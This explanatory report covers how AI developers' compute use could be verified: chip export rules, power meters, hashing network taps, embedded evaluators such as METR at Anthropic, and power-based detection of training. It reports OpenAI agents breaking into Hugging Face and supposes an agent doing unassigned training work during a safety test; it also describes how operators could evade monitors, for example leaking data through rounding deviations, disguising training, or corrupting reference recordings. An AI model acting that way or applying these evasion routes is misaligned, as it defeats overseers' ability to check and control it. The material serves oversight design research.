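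In November, BIS issued a rule of its own, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide chip licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

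The license requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach that threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing at linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid the requirement by splitting its rental among them. Based on that description, a customer might still be able to rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

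The new license requirement does not cover an American developer that runs its own model in an American data center. But the rule does make some providers establish a customer's true identity and how much computing it gets, and a verifier of internal use would start from the same two facts. A cooperative developer needs no new law, because the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose records with the customer's consent. Anthropic could therefore ask Amazon and Google to send records of its daily chip-hours directly to the evaluators it is bringing into the company.

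## The case for power meters and network taps outside the developer's control

A developer that owns its data center or rents bare-metal servers could make its chip-monitoring software omit a job, and a verifier reading the resulting file might never notice. Supporters of the third view therefore want evidence from devices the developer cannot reprogram, such as a meter on the power feed or a tap on the fiber-optic line out of the building.

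### Why measure from outside the chip

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) state the argument most clearly in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Utilization counters, on-chip clocks and memory readings all come from chips the operator controls. A verifier can rely on them only if the operator cannot tamper with the firmware (the low-level software inside a device) that reads them out, and the protections needed to prevent tampering do not exist yet. A power meter, or an antenna or thermal camera beside a server rack, measures physical effects of the computing, and its readings can reach the verifier without passing through the operator's chips or software. A verifier could also add such devices to data centers that are already running.

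Another option is to build trustworthy reporting into the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that could report how much computing a job used or which other chips they were connected to, in a form that outsiders could check. This would reveal much more than an outside meter, but the paper lists physical tampering and privacy among the unsolved problems.

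In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined operator. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate monitoring device can be simpler than an AI chip, and its designers can put security ahead of speed.

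Measurements taken outside the chip are less precise than those taken on it. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it, and that no simple formula converts physical measurements into a rate of computing. Kimpson and colleagues found that even a perfect power meter, used alone, puts only a weak limit on how much computing could be hidden.

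### Methods designed for treaties

Researchers developed most of these methods for treaties between states, not for domestic rules on internal use. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* can be read as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a shorter account of their work, has the same focus. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also covers agreements between states, and outlines a scheme that uses special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly verified data center for private computations.

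A treaty verifier has to prepare for a much stronger opponent than a domestic one does. Baker and colleagues consider cases where a government coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. An American AI developer can't order Nvidia to put a secret flaw in its chips, and an American regulator could inspect the developer's buildings and question its staff under oath. A domestic verifier might therefore only need to control the software that reads the chips' counters. Scher and Thiergart say that many of their methods would also work for domestic regulation, and they recommend further research on weaker adversaries. They also stress that access can substitute for technology, so an inspector who is allowed to read the code on a cluster may not need a new kind of sensor.

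The treaty literature also concentrates on very large activities. Baker and colleagues want to verify work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They warn that smaller deployments could fall within the margin of error of analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power or temperature. Such sensors would probably miss a breach of the 14-day wait that used only a few servers. A network tap is more promising for detecting such a breach because it can capture a single message.

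### A network tap at the data center's boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have published a detailed design for such a tap. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, even a small change gives a different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The system would work as follows:

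1. A gateway intercepts all traffic between the data center and the outside world. It sits behind the equipment that removes the outer layer of encryption, so it normally handles readable data.
2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites optional fields in each packet, such as port numbers, with random values that the operator and verifier generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a signal.
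3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash for each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. Both parties record when each hash arrives.
4. The operator stores the original traffic and an index of which prompts and outputs went into each hash.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the operator sends the originals to a separate secure facility, which checks that they produce the same hash and re-runs the model to see whether it gives the same output.

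Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The model writes 120 tokens in reply to one prompt and 70 in reply to the next. The first hash then covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator must produce both prompts and exactly those 150 packets. Changing a single token in the stored copy would give the wrong hash.

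The hash prevents the operator from rewriting the traffic afterward, and the re-run tests whether the declared model produced it. A few thousand random challenges would probably expose even rare misreporting, so the verifier does not have to check everything. If the declared work also accounts for nearly all the cluster's capacity, little is left for a hidden job.

The design depends on three assumptions. First, the gateway must be the only way out of the building, so someone has to look for hidden cables, radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines. Second, the operator must keep the originals for as long as the rules require. Third, and most difficult, the facility must be able to reproduce the model's output closely. Rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output from one run to the next, so the facility has to tolerate small deviations, which a dishonest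 operator could use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More repeatable inference would reduce the leak, and they cite recent progress on it.

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. At full scale, storage would be the larger expense. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, sends out 200 million tokens a second. If each token travels in a 200-byte message, the operator has to store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. Hard drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate is deliberately high, because compression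 and putting more tokens in each message could greatly reduce the storage needed.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete system, but its main components are already in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange, for instance, has dozens of similar network devices that timestamp trades.

For internal use, the gateway's main limitation is that it covers only what enters or leaves the data center. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for a model answering outside customers, whose replies have to leave. In the overnight job described earlier, the engineer's instruction would enter at seven in the evening and the agent's report would leave in the morning. If the agent's workspace and the code repository were in the same data center as the model, neither the 600 rounds of work nor the training run at two in the morning would pass through the gateway. The developer could then use the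 faster training code to help build its next model without the code leaving the data center.

The gateway would still have recorded the hash of the engineer's instruction to the agent. If the verifier challenged it, the operator would have to produce the instruction's text, which is better evidence of purpose than a label chosen from a menu. But a company could avoid creating this evidence by having an agent inside the data center give the instructions. If the company ran its agents in another building, every round would cross the boundary and get a timestamp. A rule based on this design would therefore have to specify where internal agents may run, or require taps inside the data center as well.

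Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for internal traffic, which are harder to build. Baker and colleagues estimate that a connection between servers may carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. A tap there would have to process data immediately or keep only random samples. Connections between individual chips are about ten times faster and often proprietary, so manufacturers might have to redesign them. Researchers have no complete method for using sampled traffic to determine whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

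### What power data already exist

The utility records the developer's power use, often every 15 minutes, even if nobody is thinking about AI rules, and the developer cannot edit the utility's copy. If the developer generates some of its own power, a verifier also needs readings from those generators.

Other records are less detailed. Grid operators publish hourly demand for whole regions, so a single site is hard to pick out. Their planning documents can show how much power a new data center has requested, but not how much it later used. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report their energy use each year, but publishes only aggregate results.

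Outsiders can use permits and satellite images to make estimates without the company's help. Permit applications for backup generators often list their number and capacity, a rough guide to the load they are meant to support. Satellite images can show construction and cooling equipment. According to Scher and Thiergart, ordinary images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from another kind, but infrared images may show a building staying at a nearly constant temperature because its chips run day and night. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement, since an operator could disguise a data center or put it underground. For a well-known developer, the images would be most useful for checking its declared list of sites.

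A verifier can also compare a site's power draw with the number of chips the developer has declared. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If a site with that many declared chips drew 145 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment, the extra 15 megawatts could be powering roughly 11,500 undeclared chips. The comparison is much less reliable when a site has several generations of chip, or ordinary servers alongside AI chips.

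The same readings could show whether a cluster was switched off. If a company promised to shut one down for two weeks, a steady load of 130 megawatts would show that the cluster was still running. But if the company promised only to stop training and use the chips for inference, the total load might change very little.

A 15-minute reading cannot settle that question because it gives only the total energy used during the interval. Thousands of chips in a training run may pause and restart together, and Scher and Thiergart report that Meta saw its power use swing by tens of megawatts while training a Llama model. A site drawing 130 megawatts uses 32.5 megawatt-hours in 15 minutes, so a 30-megawatt drop lasting 10 seconds would reduce the total by only about 0.3%, and a small change in cooling could mask the drop. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026)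 used a probe on a single chip's power supply that took about 200,000 readings a second, or 180 million in the time a utility meter takes one.

### Who would own the devices, and what they would reveal

The utility already owns and maintains the billing meter. A network tap or a finer power sensor would have to go inside a building that the operator's staff use every day and the verifier only visits. Baker and colleagues leave open which organization should run the checks. Under domestic rules, a regulator could own the devices and pay an independent contractor to install and inspect them. In a rented data center, the cloud provider controls physical access and could help guard the equipment, though its financial ties to the developer would remain a concern.

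The verifier fears that the operator will tamper with such equipment, and the operator fears that the equipment will enable spying or disrupt its work. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides can examine, with detailed scans of the devices and a complete teardown of a random sample. Tamper-evident enclosures would protect the devices between inspections, and the operator's representatives could accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control. The number of devices is also a problem, since one sensor per AI chip would mean making and installing millions worldwide. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

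Cankaya and colleagues' design does not need a processor that both sides trust. The verifier relies on its own hash processor, and the operator controls a separate device that releases the hashes on a fixed schedule, so the hash processor cannot use their timing to send information. Each side can check the other's output through a passive splitter, an optical device that copies the light in a fiber and has no software to corrupt.

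The hashes conceal the operator's data, but very short messages need extra protection. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together, so that there are too many possibilities to try.

The originals that the operator hands over during a challenge are more sensitive. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing such material in a "trusted cluster", where the verifier supplies and secures the machines and the operator controls what information leaves. The verifier might receive only a pass or a fail. That could work for a precise question, such as whether a particular model produced an output. Judging the purpose of an engineer's request would be harder, because somebody has to read and interpret it. Baker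 and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this, since the operator could have their memory wiped afterward.

Detailed sensor data need similar protection. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A sensor precise enough to identify what a chip is working on could also expose trade secrets, whereas a 15-minute power reading reveals little that a competitor could use.

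## The case against relying on records

Power meters and network taps don't show why a company ran a job, and the developer's own log records the purpose only as a label that somebody chose. Some evaluators conclude that outsiders need people inside the company who can ask questions and try the models. Developers, on the other hand, worry that detailed logs expose trade secrets, put staff under surveillance and collect sensitive material where thieves can reach it.

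### Why evaluators want to be inside

After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR said that outsiders investigating such incidents would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

A log shows what a model did on one occasion, but an investigator who can rerun the model can also find out why. Suppose a log from a 14-day wait shows that an agent assigned to run a safety test spent three hours speeding up the company's training code instead. If the agent does the same in 18 of 20 reruns with the original instructions, an engineer probably didn't ask for it. If it never does so in the reruns, somebody may have given it an instruction that is missing from the log.

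People inside a developer can also learn about decisions that nobody typed into a computer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models take shape in training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees. An evaluator who sat in on the meeting where a team planned the overnight job would know the job's purpose without opening the content log.

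The effect of a job is harder to establish than its purpose. In a randomized trial of early-2025 AI tools, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI. A request log from that trial would have recorded a lot of AI use but not the delay. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but a log still cannot show how long the same work would have taken without them.

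### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic in October 2026 is the best test so far of what access can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. METR's list of the internal data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, the compute used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so the assessment rested on records and conversations.

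METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's score on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

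The records left considerable room for judgment, since different ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) explain that METR also warned that the speed-up might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade.

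METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but much less certain of its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR could use compute records to rule out one cause, but had to weigh the others using interviews, internal analyses and its own judgment. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, gave METR an opinion that no usage log would contain. They said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that they had seen "signs of life".

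### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and said it made redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. This may be the most worrying conclusion in the assessment, and outsiders can't examine the details behind it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

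Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could investigate. Midway through the investigation, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR could have answered much of that question from job scheduler entries and project labels. It had people inside the company, but that did not help when Anthropic withheld the relevant records.

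METR's access exposed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

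In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR needed the private report and other internal data to make these judgments. It could have compared the two versions of the report without working on site at the company.

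### How much staff can tell an outsider

Staff surveys have their own weaknesses. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

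METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR recommended better surveys, but also other kinds of evidence that could reveal progress earlier.

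Unlike surveys, interviews allow follow-up questions. But 15 interviews are still a small sample, and the people interviewed may share the same mistaken impression of how much AI helps them. An engineer can more reliably say what last night's compute job was for than whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress.

### Anthropic's plans for embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish but can require them to remove certain categories of information.

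METR had weaker terms for a review it published five days after the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed publication without redactions, whereas it redacted most of the strongest evidence from the assessment based on deep access. Evaluators who see more secrets will probably have more conclusions that they cannot fully explain in public, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

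Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the company's models. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

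In its safety roadmap, the company promises a policy proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. As of early December, the proposal had not appeared.

Critics doubt that evaluators such as METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the October assessment, one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Government funding and a legal right of entry would address METR's dependence on Anthropic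 but would not remove the social ties.

Supporters of embedding disagree about what evaluators should do once inside. Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks most of the companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers can also judge the evaluators. Apollo's approach suits a promise such as the 14-day wait, once the company has defined which research counts, while Cotra's suits a question that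 no single claim covers, such as how much AI is speeding up research.

### Secrecy, surveillance and theft

Anthropic has a reason for its redactions beyond ordinary commercial secrecy. If the public worries that AI is improving too fast, publishing methods that help every developer improve faster could make the problem worse. But a developer could give the same reason for withholding information that is merely embarrassing, and an outsider who can't see the redacted passage couldn't tell the difference.

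Anthropic is already building central records for its own security, so outside oversight would mainly require it to give evaluators access to them. A developer with looser record-keeping would have to change more.

Staff also have reason to object, because the records could expose their own use of the models. Anthropic wants its internal environment to be "intensively monitored and comprehensively understood", and its planned AI searches of the records would cover employees as well as models. A content log could include an engineer's question about an illness, a draft complaint about a manager, or a draft letter to a regulator about a broken safety promise. If managers can read that letter, the engineer may never send it, and outsiders would lose a source of evidence. A company could reduce the harm by limiting who can search the log, recording each search, and giving staff a separate, unlogged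 channel to the evaluators.

A large content log would also be easier to steal than a model. The text of the overnight job might reach 120,000 tokens, or about half a megabyte. If a company ran 10,000 similar jobs a day, a week of logs would take up about 35 gigabytes, compared with about a terabyte for a large model's weights. Those logs could contain code, failed experiments and plans for the next model. Some customers avoid this risk through zero data retention, under which the model provider, with some exceptions, does not store their prompts and outputs after processing.

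Giving evaluators a copy of the logs creates another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. Evaluators can avoid the extra copy by reading the logs on the developer's equipment, but the developer can then see what they look at.

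### What supporters of records reply

People who favor records can point out that METR's assessment depended on them, since benchmark scores, compute figures and internal release dates provided much of its evidence. Rerunning a model also requires the company to have kept the right weights, instructions and tools.

Evaluators also need logs to decide whom to question. In the earlier example of a 14-day wait, 5,000 runs carried the label "safety testing". If six evaluators, each working separately, spent 20 minutes asking about each run, they could cover 1,440 runs in ten eight-hour working days. They would have to use the log to choose the most suspicious ones.

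People also leave companies and forget what they did. METR finished its assessment on October 29, and some of the researchers it interviewed may later join competitors. If a regulator asks in 2027 what a team did in September 2026, a dated log may be better evidence than anyone's memory, provided the company has kept it intact.

Several parts of this dispute are factual and could be tested. A developer could give one team only the logs from a past month and another team the logs, interviews and access to the models, then compare their conclusions. Evaluators could check engineers' accounts of a sample of jobs against the full transcripts. A second evaluator could examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. Measuring how much a leaked log would help a competitor would be harder, but independent engineers could review a sample and estimate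 how much work it would save. These tests would not settle the political questions of how much monitoring employees should accept and how much secrecy a company should be allowed while it makes promises to the public.

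## Can telemetry tell training from inference?

Several of the checks above depend on recognizing training from meter or chip readings. A cloud provider would have to do this to date the end of a training run, as would an inspector trying to confirm that a cluster was only running finished models. Four studies from 2026 suggest this is possible when the training takes its usual form and nobody is hiding it. Their results are weaker for disguised training, and none reports results for reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of the computing in model development.

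### Why a training run has a rhythm

In training, each chip runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), then works backward through it to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass). The chips then exchange and combine their results and update the weights. No chip can start the next batch until the exchange is finished, so thousands of chips compute and wait at the same times.

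An Nvidia H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate with other chips, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to cope with these swings. A job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The cycle of computing and communicating repeats about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which studies the effect on the electricity grid, puts the computing phase at 55% to 80% of each cycle.

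This rhythm stands out more as the cluster grows. If 10,000 chips each swing by 100 watts in step, their total power draw swings by 1 megawatt. When the chips swing at unrelated times, most of the swings cancel out, and the typical fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 10 kilowatts. An analyst who breaks the power readings down by frequency will see the synchronized cycle as a sharp peak.

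Inference has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes heavy computation, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which draws less power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which presents a method for predicting data-center power from measurements, describes chips shifting rapidly between these two stages and idling. Servers also add new requests to a batch as old ones finish, so the mix of work changes at every step. Chips that share one copy of a model work in sync, but separate copies don't need to.

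Some inference can also look like training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a set of measured power traces, shows a repeating pattern in inference under a steady test load, where requests start together, finish at similar times and are replaced by the next group. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) warn in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that bulk evaluations and servers that only read prompts may also have a training-like cycle. A developer runs many bulk evaluations when it has just finished a model, so the safety tests permitted during a 14-day wait could be the inference that looks most like training.

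Training also uses more energy per token. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. But someone with only a power meter doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, and a chip processing long prompts can work as hard as one used for training. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of the 286 difficult non-training cases they examined on one type of chip had a ratio of arithmetic to data movement within the range typical of training. A detector therefore needs to track how the readings change over time.

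### Four tests of detection

Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine of the built-in counters on Nvidia chips once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around one chip's power cable and took 10 million readings a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated what a power meter for a whole data center would record. In a separate study, Kimpson used a probe on one chip to check for work that differed from what the operator had declared.

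| Study | Data | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute power traces | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs within a day |
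| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 scored episodes detected |

Rahman and Tajdari's runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each 30-second window of readings. They also trained it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each model had been the one left out. It was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work every time, so a verifier might not have to build a new detector whenever Nvidia releases a new chip.

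Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They tested their detector on models not used to develop it. The most recognizable part of training was the weight update. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

That dip differs from the once-a-second cycle of a large cluster, because a single chip has no other chips to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues measured one chip in training, the cycle changed the chip's 370-watt draw by only a few watts. Good results from a probe on one chip are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a meter for a whole building would work.

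A detector at the building level has to cope with a rhythm that drifts. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow an entire run for anywhere from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues dealt with this by adapting a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how far the fluctuation at each frequency stands out from the typical level in that frame.
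3. Find the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest fluctuations, subtracting a penalty whenever the path jumps to another frequency.
4. Average the result over the frames, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. Its power fluctuated a lot, but no single, slowly changing frequency stayed strong for long. A simpler test for a fixed peak detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The path-following method detected every run with moderate drift and 96% of runs at the highest level of drift tested.

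The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Data-center operators may not record power this often. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where the monitoring system polls power equipment at most once every three seconds. A verifier could not run this test on a copy of Meta's readings and would need a faster meter.

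### Disguised training

All four studies also tested disguised training. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the detector on them. It caught every disguise it had trained on. Its average accuracy was 95.2% against unfamiliar disguises designed without inside knowledge of the detector. The range of 43% to 87% comes from disguises designed with that knowledge, which Rahman and Tajdari compare to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. On servers with several chips, the detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, including unfamiliar kinds.

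Disguises also slow the work. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguises most effective against their meter required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. If the 93% figure held for a large model, a run that normally took 30 days would take about 58 on the same chips. Few developers in a close race would accept that delay. But a two-hour experiment would take less than four hours, and a developer might accept that to avoid a rule.

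Longer monitoring usually makes disguised training easier to detect. In the facility simulation, the best disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many windows, they caught 44% of these disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% looked so much like ordinary inference that the test would probably never have caught them.

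Combining sensors can also improve detection. In 49 of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, a plug-in meter measured the power of the whole computer. Some disguises that worked against the chip counters made the rest of the machine draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary work. A developer would then need a disguise that worked against both the counters and the meter.

### Comparing activity with declared work

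In Kimpson's method, the verifier first records the chip doing its declared work, which in this study meant reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. A program learns what these recordings have in common and flags any later five-second window that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate how undeclared work might be disguised. The program raises an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows.

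Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in declared inference. Kimpson excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. For 47 of them, an alarm was already active when the episode began, which slightly weakens the result. The test for false alarms covered 8.8 hours of declared work, but almost all of that was idle time and only 28 minutes was inference. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but with so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

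The method depends on two sets of reference recordings, one that defines normal work and one that sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included only token generation in both, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier would notice. When Kimpson put idle recordings in the second set but not the first, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

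An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by including training in the reference recording. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor on known training. This test would have exposed the problem in the case with the misplaced idle recordings, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training, compared with 100% when it worked properly. However, the test can miss a corrupted reference, because with some of them the monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed training that was better hidden.

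This approach would suit a cluster that does the same few jobs every day, such as answering customers' requests. A research cluster would be much harder to monitor, because staff constantly try new code and the verifier would need a recording of each new kind of work. Each kind of work would also need to be recorded in more than one session, because references based on a few minutes of token generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and Kimpson's monitor was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip did undeclared non-AI work.

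Detectors trained to recognize training can fail in a different way, by misclassifying recordings from a new setting. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors to the new recordings. The detector trained on disguises flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed all of one kind of hidden training. Both studies used the same type of chip, but Kimpson's model was much smaller, with 168 million weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% may not hold in other settings, and their detectors give a verifier no warning when it doesn't.

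### What a 3% false-positive rate means

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. The newer studies provide some figures, including a 3.06% false-positive rate for Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which uses power along with other readings. Most of the work a verifier checks may not be training, so even at that rate, false alarms could make up a large share of the cases it flags.

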